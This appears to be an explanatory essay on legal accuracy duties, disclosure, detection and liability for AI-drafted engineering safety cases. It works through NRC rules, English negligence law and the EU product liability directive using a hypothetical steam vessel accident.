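American nuclear law covers AI-drafted submissions without mentioning AI. The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually called 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information an applicant or licensee gives the commission to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The same requirement applies to records that the law or the licence requires it to keep. The eCFR's *§ 53.070 Completeness and accuracy of information* imposes nearly the same duty on companies that use the newer Part 53 licensing route.

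The duty falls on the company, and the rule has no exception for text that came from a contractor or a model. Believing the draft does not help the company much either. In the 1970s the Virginia Electric and Power Company made statements to the NRC about geological faults at the site of its North Anna plant. Everyone agreed that the company had believed them, and in a related case the licensing board found the site safe. The NRC still fined the company $32,500 for seven false statements, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the fine in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

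The court accepted the NRC's view that a company can be liable without knowing a statement is false, and that silence about a major issue can count as a false statement. Information is material if a reasonable member of the NRC's staff should consider it in doing their job. The case arose under an older statute, nine years before 10 CFR 50.9 existed, but the newer rule doesn't mention intent either.

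The company escaped two other charges, which concerned a consultant's opinion. The consultant had sincerely held the opinion and had based it on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. An applicant seems unlikely to succeed in treating a model's output as this kind of expert opinion unless people can show that an adequate investigation lies behind it. They would look for evidence of that investigation in a provenance record.

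Suppose an applicant submits a draft that gives 900 °C as the top of a reactor's operating range, when 900 °C is really the safety limit. Under the NRC's enforcement policy, the consequences depend heavily on timing:

| What happens | Usual result |
|---|---|
| The applicant promptly finds and corrects the error before the NRC relies on the figure or questions it | No enforcement action |
| The error comes to light after the NRC has relied on the figure or questioned it | Some action, even if the applicant corrects it |
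| The figure was right at the time, new information shows it to be wrong, and the applicant then corrects it | No citation |

This gives applicants a good reason to keep checking after they submit. The second part of 10 CFR 50.9 is more awkward because it depends on what the company has identified. A company must tell the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public safety, and it breaks this part only if it has identified the significance. If an AI critic flags the 900 °C figure overnight and nobody reads the log, it is unclear whether the company has identified it.

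An AI critic's warning probably doesn't count as the company's knowledge of an error until a person recognises what it means, though no ruling seems to address the point. The company would be unwise to rely on this, because the enforcement policy treats "clear opportunities to identify the error" as a reason to take an inaccurate submission more seriously, and an unread warning looks like such an opportunity. A company that runs critics every night therefore needs someone to read the serious objections every morning.

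### Whether to disclose the use of AI

Disclosure lets a reviewer know where to direct questions and which model to avoid using for the review. Knowing which model to avoid becomes more important as regulators adopt AI themselves. The NRC's plans for generative AI include reviewing applications to renew reactor licences or raise a reactor's power. Clients may also want a say in whether their confidential data goes into someone else's software.

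The argument against labelling AI-drafted documents is that a label can mislead. Readers may distrust a sound document because an AI drafted it, which puts companies that disclose their use of AI at a disadvantage to those that hide it. As AI drafting becomes normal, readers will also learn nothing from the statement "We used AI to prepare this document". Signatories can also use a warning that AI text may contain errors to excuse mistakes they should have caught.

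These objections are mostly to vague disclosure. A useful statement would be something like "Model A drafted sections 4 to 6 from the listed sources. Engineers wrote the hazard list before seeing any AI output." A reviewer can check those two sentences against the record.

Disclosure rules vary widely. PEGNL's guideline requires disclosure to clients, regulators and other stakeholders, and clients must also be told when AI affects a project's outcome, timeline or cost. The guidelines of the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors do not require telling clients, which matches the ethics board's answer in the NSPE case. In Britain, a Nuclear Institute strategy document calls for guidance on using generative AI for technical documents and safety cases.

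The NRC does not regulate AI as a standalone technology and considers its existing rules generally sufficient. 10 CFR 50.9 does not expressly require an applicant to name its drafting tool, but the North Anna test of materiality might sometimes require disclosure. An NRC reviewer deciding how far to trust a hazard list should want to know that an AI wrote it and that engineers only edited it, but would hardly care that an AI had formatted the tables. An applicant who isn't sure whether to disclose could ask at a pre-application meeting, since the NRC has found such meetings helpful for AI used in plants.

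### Can an assessor detect undisclosed drafting?

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (April 2026) suggests that software can distinguish assurance cases written by people from those written by GPT-4o. The study trained neural networks on 46 cases by people and 217 by GPT-4o. The networks received each case as a diagram, with the text of every element and the links between elements. The abstract reports an F1 score of about 0.94, and the best networks reached 0.98.

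F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged cases that really are AI-written, with recall R, the share of AI-written cases that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The test set contained 61 AI cases and only 11 human ones. A detector that labels every case "AI" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 61/72, or 0.85, so its F1 score is 0.92. The best networks did better, getting 70 of the 72 right, but their F1 score implies that at least one of the two errors was a human case labelled as AI.

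One or two false accusations among 11 human-written cases is a high error rate. If an assessor receives 100 safety cases, 10 of them secretly AI-drafted, a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag about 8 to 16 of the 90 human-written ones. Eleven cases are also too few to measure the rate well.

The networks may not have learned to recognise AI writing at all. Of the 46 human cases, 39 came from a drone project that used a different format from all the AI cases, so the networks could have identified most of the human cases by format alone. The AI cases also had no links between their elements until the researchers had GPT-4o add them, and the researchers acknowledge that the networks may have detected traces of that step. All the AI cases came from one model released in 2024. An engineer who uses a newer model and edits its draft would probably be much harder to catch.

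Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't show whether the argument is sound, and the researchers don't claim it could. They suggest using a detector to pick out cases for closer inspection. But a perfect one would have passed the Nimrod's flawed safety case, which people wrote without a language model. Assessors would do better to ask for the provenance record and question the signatory about it.

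### Records that nobody reads

Record-keeping could easily make safety cases worse. The pump's record for one claim has 11 entries, so 200 claims would need 2,200, while ONR is already trying to remove duplication from its guidance. Engineers who have to fill in thousands of entries will start copying and pasting, and the AI tool will suggest text for the rest.

Past failures suggest which entries would matter in an investigation:

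| Failure | Entry that would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Hyatt walkways | The calculation behind the answer about the second rod, or a note that nobody had done one |
| Ariane 5 | Why three variables had no protection, and for which rocket that was safe |
| 737 MAX | Which revision of the MCAS requirements the safety assessment covered |
| Florida bridge | What the reviewer did not check |

The decision record for a safety argument states each decision, the reason for it, the version it applied to and the gaps that remained, rather than how someone produced the text. When AI drafts the argument, the record should also include rejected criticisms. If an error in a claim could kill someone, a person should write these entries, in a page or less. Software can store the prompts, outputs and search logs for every claim, and nobody needs to read them unless something goes wrong. These logs are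 worth keeping because they cost almost nothing to store and nobody can recreate them later.

A company's own records would matter more under changes the NRC has proposed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, licensees with an acceptable programme for checking their methods could change some of those methods without the NRC review they previously needed. Later inspectors would depend largely on what the company had written down.

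A company can easily test whether a record is useful by giving it to an engineer from another project with a question, such as "Why did you believe that the alarm would wake a four-year-old's parents in time?" If the engineer can't find the answer in 15 minutes, the record is only paperwork. The pump's record would fail this test because it covers when the alarm sounds but not whether anyone hears it.

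## Who pays when an approved document was wrong

A safety case can pass every review and still contain a dangerous mistake. If that mistake hurts someone, courts and insurers must decide who pays. Judges have so far rarely applied liability rules to AI-drafted documents, so a hypothetical accident is the easiest way to see how the rules fit together.

### A wrong pressure limit

A food factory in England sterilises tins in a large steam vessel. The manufacturer tested the vessel once at 9 bar, but the limit for daily use is 6 bar. The factory hires an engineering firm to write a safety case, and the firm's AI tool writes that the vessel is "rated for 9 bar". Two AI critics find "9 bar" in the test report and raise no objection. The firm's engineer signs the safety case. A separate firm reviews it without opening the test report, and the factory resets its safety valve to 9 bar.

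A year of overloading weakens the door, which bursts open at 8 bar. A worker and a visitor suffer severe burns, and flying metal wrecks the visitor's car. The two people claim £3 million between them, and the factory loses £1 million in production.

| Possible defendant | Main claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Signed without checking the figure | Few engineers could pay £3 million, so claimants usually sue the employer |
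| Engineering firm | Answers for its engineer's carelessness, and broke its contract with the factory | The contract may limit what the factory can recover |
| Independent reviewer | Carelessly passed the document | Its contract may not have covered checking sources |
| Factory, the duty holder | Owed its worker a safe workplace | The visitor may have to prove that the factory itself was careless |
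| AI supplier | Sold a tool that misstates limits | Contract terms, and doubt about whether it owed strangers anything |

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains how existing English law would handle claims of this kind. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, which published it in July 2026. It doesn't bind judges, but Whittaker, who advised on it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026) that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

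An employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, so the engineering firm is liable for its engineer's. Nobody is liable in this way for the AI, because it isn't a legal person. The injured therefore have to find a human mistake, which is easy here because the engineer never looked up the limit.

The worker has the simplest claim. An English employer's duty to keep its staff safe can't be transferred to a contractor, and Whittaker notes that someone with a duty of this kind can't escape it by blaming an AI developer. The factory would have to pay and then try to recover the money from the others. It may not recover everything, because the vessel's nameplate probably shows 6 bar and whoever reset the valve could have read it.

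### What a competent engineer would have done

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the engineer owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. The profession largely sets that standard. Under the Bolam test, a professional isn't negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts. The test still applies when a clinician uses AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), and there is no obvious reason to treat engineers differently.

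Expert witnesses would tell the court how competent engineers use AI tools. Engineering bodies currently tell engineers to check AI output independently, so approval by two AI critics is a poor defence for a wrong figure that an engineer could have looked up in three minutes.

That could change if most good engineers eventually leave such checks to software that is nearly always right. An engineer who does the same may then not be negligent when the software fails. The visitor would need someone else to sue, and might not find anyone.

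AI can also make the standard stricter. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the taskforce's view that a professional can be liable for not using AI. The taskforce's examples include a radiologist who doesn't use an extremely effective and reasonably priced system for spotting tumours, and an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could read.

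Financial regulators have already punished companies for a similar failure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites enforcement against two Australian companies, the bank Westpac and the casino operator Crown, in which the lack of adequate automated systems was itself the breach.

The engineering equivalent might be a cheap tool that compares every number in a safety case with its source. A claimant would have to show that competent engineers were using such tools at the time and that such a tool would have caught the error. Running today's tool on the old document wouldn't prove this, because it may be better than anything available then. The defence could point out that two AI critics had already missed the error.

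An engineer who overrules a critic isn't automatically negligent if the critic turns out to be right. A tool can be better than engineers on average and still be wrong about a particular vessel. The court would want to know why the engineer disagreed, and a reason written down at the time would be much more convincing than one given after the accident.

### Negligence when a person has to oversee the AI

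American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent for skipping a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an engineer's time costs £100 an hour, so that a three-minute check costs £5. If there is one chance in 100,000 that the pressure limit is wrong and leads to a £4 million accident, P × L is £40, and skipping the check is negligent. For a statement about the history of the factory, P × L might be a penny. The formula therefore supports checking every safety-critical item and only sampling the rest.

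Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the formula fails when the law requires a person to oversee AI. If a hospital buys a system because it sees patterns in scans that doctors can't, no amount of effort lets a doctor verify its output, so B is effectively infinite. Courts may assume in hindsight that someone was careless because an accident happened, which makes the overseer a "liability sponge", much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

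This is a bigger problem for scans than for most safety documents. Anyone can compare 9 bar with 6 bar. A missing hazard is harder to spot, but an engineer can search for hazards separately instead of reviewing the AI's list. If the search takes 40 hours, B is £4,000, which is large but finite.

Htin proposes three duties:

- The organisation using the AI must design the work so that people can really oversee it, and train them for the AI's failures.
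- The developer must show that the system is robust. If it causes harm that nobody can explain, the court presumes that the developer was negligent unless it followed a recognised risk management standard.
- Both must monitor the system in use and report failures.

The duty on the organisation would help an engineer who received 2,000 rows on Thursday to sign on Friday. Injured people could sue the firm for arranging the work badly, and their case wouldn't depend on how carefully the engineer read. The presumption against developers would help little in the steam vessel case, because the harm is easy to explain. A developer could also follow every step of a standard and still sell a tool that confuses test pressures with working limits.

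Colorado Lawyer's *AI Assisted Decision Making and Emerging Tort Liability* suggests asking whether the AI assisted the decision or replaced it. AI can replace a decision without anyone intending it to, for instance when workload makes disagreement slow and difficult. The difference would show up in the firm's records. If its engineers had accepted 4,000 AI-drafted claims in a row without changing one, a court could reasonably doubt that they were making the decisions.

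The EU's AI Act requires people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to understand and override them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that regulators and clients struggle to verify this ability. It cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans. All of them could override the AI, but automation bias still accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its assistance.

### Why the supplier rarely pays

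The engineering firm will want the AI supplier to share the loss, but the first obstacle is its contract with the supplier. Whittaker explains that English law leaves businesses largely free to divide risk and limit liability. Suppose the firm pays £20,000 a year for the tool, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. Even if a judge thought the supplier was a quarter to blame for the £4 million loss, the firm might recover £20,000 instead of £1 million. The contract may also require the customer to check all output, which lets the supplier argue that the firm caused the loss itself.

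ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by an AI agent. A large engineering firm may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one will probably have to accept what it is offered.

The worker and the visitor never signed the supplier's contract, so its limits on liability generally don't bind them, but they have to prove negligence. Whittaker's summary suggests that the maker of a narrow application is likely to be liable for careless work, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't liable for uses it couldn't foresee or that others hadn't tested enough. A company that sells a tool for writing safety cases is therefore much more exposed to claims than the developer of the underlying model. If the engineer used an ordinary chatbot, the people injured may have no realistic claim against any AI company.

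Strict liability would spare claimants from proving carelessness. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the maker of a defective product pays even if it took every care. But the Act covers tangible goods, and Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce thinks the Act is unlikely to cover most AI tools that professionals use. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, intends to review this.

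Och (2026) writes in *Negligence & AI* that the United States has no single federal standard for harm from AI, so people increasingly sue for negligence. She expects courts in different places to rule inconsistently. A firm with offices in ten states could face several versions of the same rule.

### The EU's new directive

The EU has answered part of the question for software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault, and it counts software as a product, including AI used through the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

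The directive also says that information is not a product. If the steam vessel had been in an EU country, each item would fall roughly as follows:

| Item | Is it a product? |
|---|---|
| Steam vessel | Yes, but it burst because the factory ran it above its limit |
| Safety case | Probably not, because it is information |
| Engineer's advice | No, because it is a service |
| AI drafting tool | Yes |
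| A design file that directs the machine making the vessel's door | Yes, as a "digital manufacturing file" |

So the injured people would have to argue that the drafting tool was defective and the defect caused their burns. The supplier would reply that its software only produced information, and that people read it, approved it and reset the valve. The injured people could answer that drafting tools produce only information, so this defence would exempt them all from a law that expressly covers software.

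The directive's text doesn't settle the argument. Its exclusion of information mentions media files and e-books, whose contents an author chose, whereas here the software generated the false figure. But the directive also describes software as causing damage "through its execution", which fits a faulty valve controller better than a document containing an error. Injured people would also have to show that the tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong number may not prove that. The supplier's records could help if they showed that the tool often confused test pressures with working limits.

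If a court accepted the claim, the directive would remove several of the supplier's usual defences. The supplier couldn't use contract terms to limit its liability to the injured worker. A warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't be enough to make a defective product safe. The engineer's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the supplier owes the worker, although national law may let the supplier recover some of that money from the engineering firm.

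Professional users get much less. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The worker and the visitor can claim, and the visitor's claim can include the car if it wasn't used only for work. The factory can't claim for lost production, and the engineering firm can't claim for a ruined reputation or a wasted subscription. Both would have to rely on their contracts.

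### A stronger claim over the insulin pump

The directive is much more useful to someone hurt by a device. The insulin pump is clearly a product, so its manufacturer is liable for a defect whether a person or an AI wrote the safety case. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users, who would include small children, and whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. An alarm that sounds 15 hours late would count heavily against the company.

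The company could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI models that critique safety arguments will make this harder to prove. If a widely available model could have identified the delay, the defect was discoverable, even if the company never used one.

The safety case and its provenance record become evidence. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume the pump defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

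This gives companies a reason not to log the criticisms they reject. A log might show that an AI critic warned about low flow and an engineer dismissed the warning. A company can't disclose a log it never kept, so a cynical lawyer might advise against keeping one. But without a log, the company will struggle to rebut a presumption against it or show that it had a good reason to reject the warning, and it must still keep any records the law requires.

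The directive doesn't cover nuclear accidents that are already covered by international conventions the country has ratified, so it adds little for reactor safety cases. National parliaments also have to write it into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many were slow to do so. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 member states that had finished and 12 that had drafts. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, and may have to rely on older national rules.

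### Insurance and advice to engineering firms

The engineering firm in the example would ask its professional indemnity insurer to pay. Many such policies cover negligent work whatever tools were used, but an insurer could exclude "any loss arising from the use of AI". The insurer might then refuse the steam vessel claim, even though the engineer made the ordinary mistake of not opening a report. If it did, the firm might be unable to pay the £3 million, and the injured would depend on the factory's insurance.

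A policy that doesn't mention AI can also lead to a dispute. Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare updates from UK Jurisdiction Taskforce* advises insurers to decide deliberately whether to cover or exclude AI. A firm should get its insurer's decision in writing before it starts drafting with AI, and check that its reviewer's policy covers AI-drafted documents too.

The most detailed advice for engineering firms comes from the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), based on interviews with 21 engineers, clients, insurers, lawyers, regulators and technology specialists. It tells firms to reassess their insurance as they adopt AI, and to check client contracts for new clauses on disclosure, confidentiality and approval of AI use. It also advises them to record their engineering judgements, though not every exchange with a model, and to expect to be asked why they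 didn't use an AI review.

The institute, which is linked to a trade association for engineering companies, reports that its interviewees think poor professional practice creates liability, rather than AI. That describes negligence law fairly well, but under strict liability the pump company pays however good its practice was. The interviewees were also chosen for their experience with AI, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most firms do.

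A couple of them said that litigation over AI-assisted engineering was "beginning to evolve", but the institute names no case. Whittaker says very few cases about liability for AI of any kind have reached the courts. Firms therefore have to plan mostly from general principles.

In the English cases *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, lawyers cited cases that didn't exist. Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence lessons from Ayinde* concludes that failing to verify AI-generated material may breach a lawyer's standard of care and lead to a negligence claim. An engineer who signs an invented test result is in a similar position. But an opponent in court will usually look up a citation, while nobody at the factory had a reason to look up the pressure limit. The rulings also depended partly on lawyers' duties to the court, which engineers writing safety cases don't have.

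### Four ways to change the rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, then withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a later debate, held in October, in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies behave, and doesn't establish who must compensate an injured worker.

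**Strict liability for suppliers** would make them pay for harmful errors whether or not they were careless. If one AI-drafted safety case in 10,000 led to a £4 million accident, the supplier would pay an average of £400 per document. The supplier would have a strong reason to fix common confusions, and would raise its prices or forbid customers from using the tool for safety work. Htin worries about the effect on innovation and open-source developers, though the EU directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a business. A more serious problem is that engineers might check less if the supplier always paid. No expert approves Van Sparrentak's charger before it explodes, whereas a safety case passes through several people whose job is to find mistakes. Strict liability therefore makes more sense for AI that acts on its own than for AI that drafts.

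**Shared liability** would divide the cost among everyone who contributed. This keeps them all involved, but fixed shares can weaken their incentive to check. Suppose a £100 check would prevent £400 of expected losses. A reviewer who always bears 20% of the losses would spend £100 to save £80, and so has a financial reason to skip the check. Courts can avoid this by assigning a larger share to whoever could have caught the error most cheaply. For the pressure limit, that is probably the engineer. For a fault that appears in thousands of customers' drafts, it is the supplier.

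Suppliers would try to reduce their share of the blame by asking users to confirm that they had checked everything. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that AI agents should stop and get a person's agreement before risky steps, and that an informed and specific waiver could increase the user's share. For the steam vessel, a useful stop would show the engineer the page with the 6 bar limit, because people would mostly learn to tick a box marked "I have reviewed this document" without checking the document.

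Mandatory insurance would make it more likely that victims get paid even if a small firm goes bankrupt. British employers already have to insure against injuries to their staff, but that requirement doesn't cover visitors. Insurers could also charge careless firms more, but they would have trouble identifying them. With one accident per 10,000 documents, an insurer that covers 2,000 documents a year would see one accident every five years on average. It would have to base its prices on questionnaires, and firms would learn which answers lowered their premiums. Insurers would learn more by planting errors in a firm's drafts to see whether the firm catches them.

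**Safe harbours** would protect people who can document a proper review. Htin cites a Texas law that protects AI developers who follow a recognised risk management framework. A similar rule for engineers would encourage good records and might reassure careful engineers who are afraid to sign anything. It would also encourage lengthy paperwork that doesn't show the review was sound. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, warns against substituting documentation for justification and suggests that regulators could instead count missing evidence against the operator or supplier.

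A safe harbour would carry less risk if it created only a presumption of care, which an injured person could rebut by showing that nobody had opened the test report. It should also leave the worker's claim against the factory intact. Otherwise the engineer, the reviewer and the supplier could all avoid liability by producing complete files, and the worker would have to pay for the accident.
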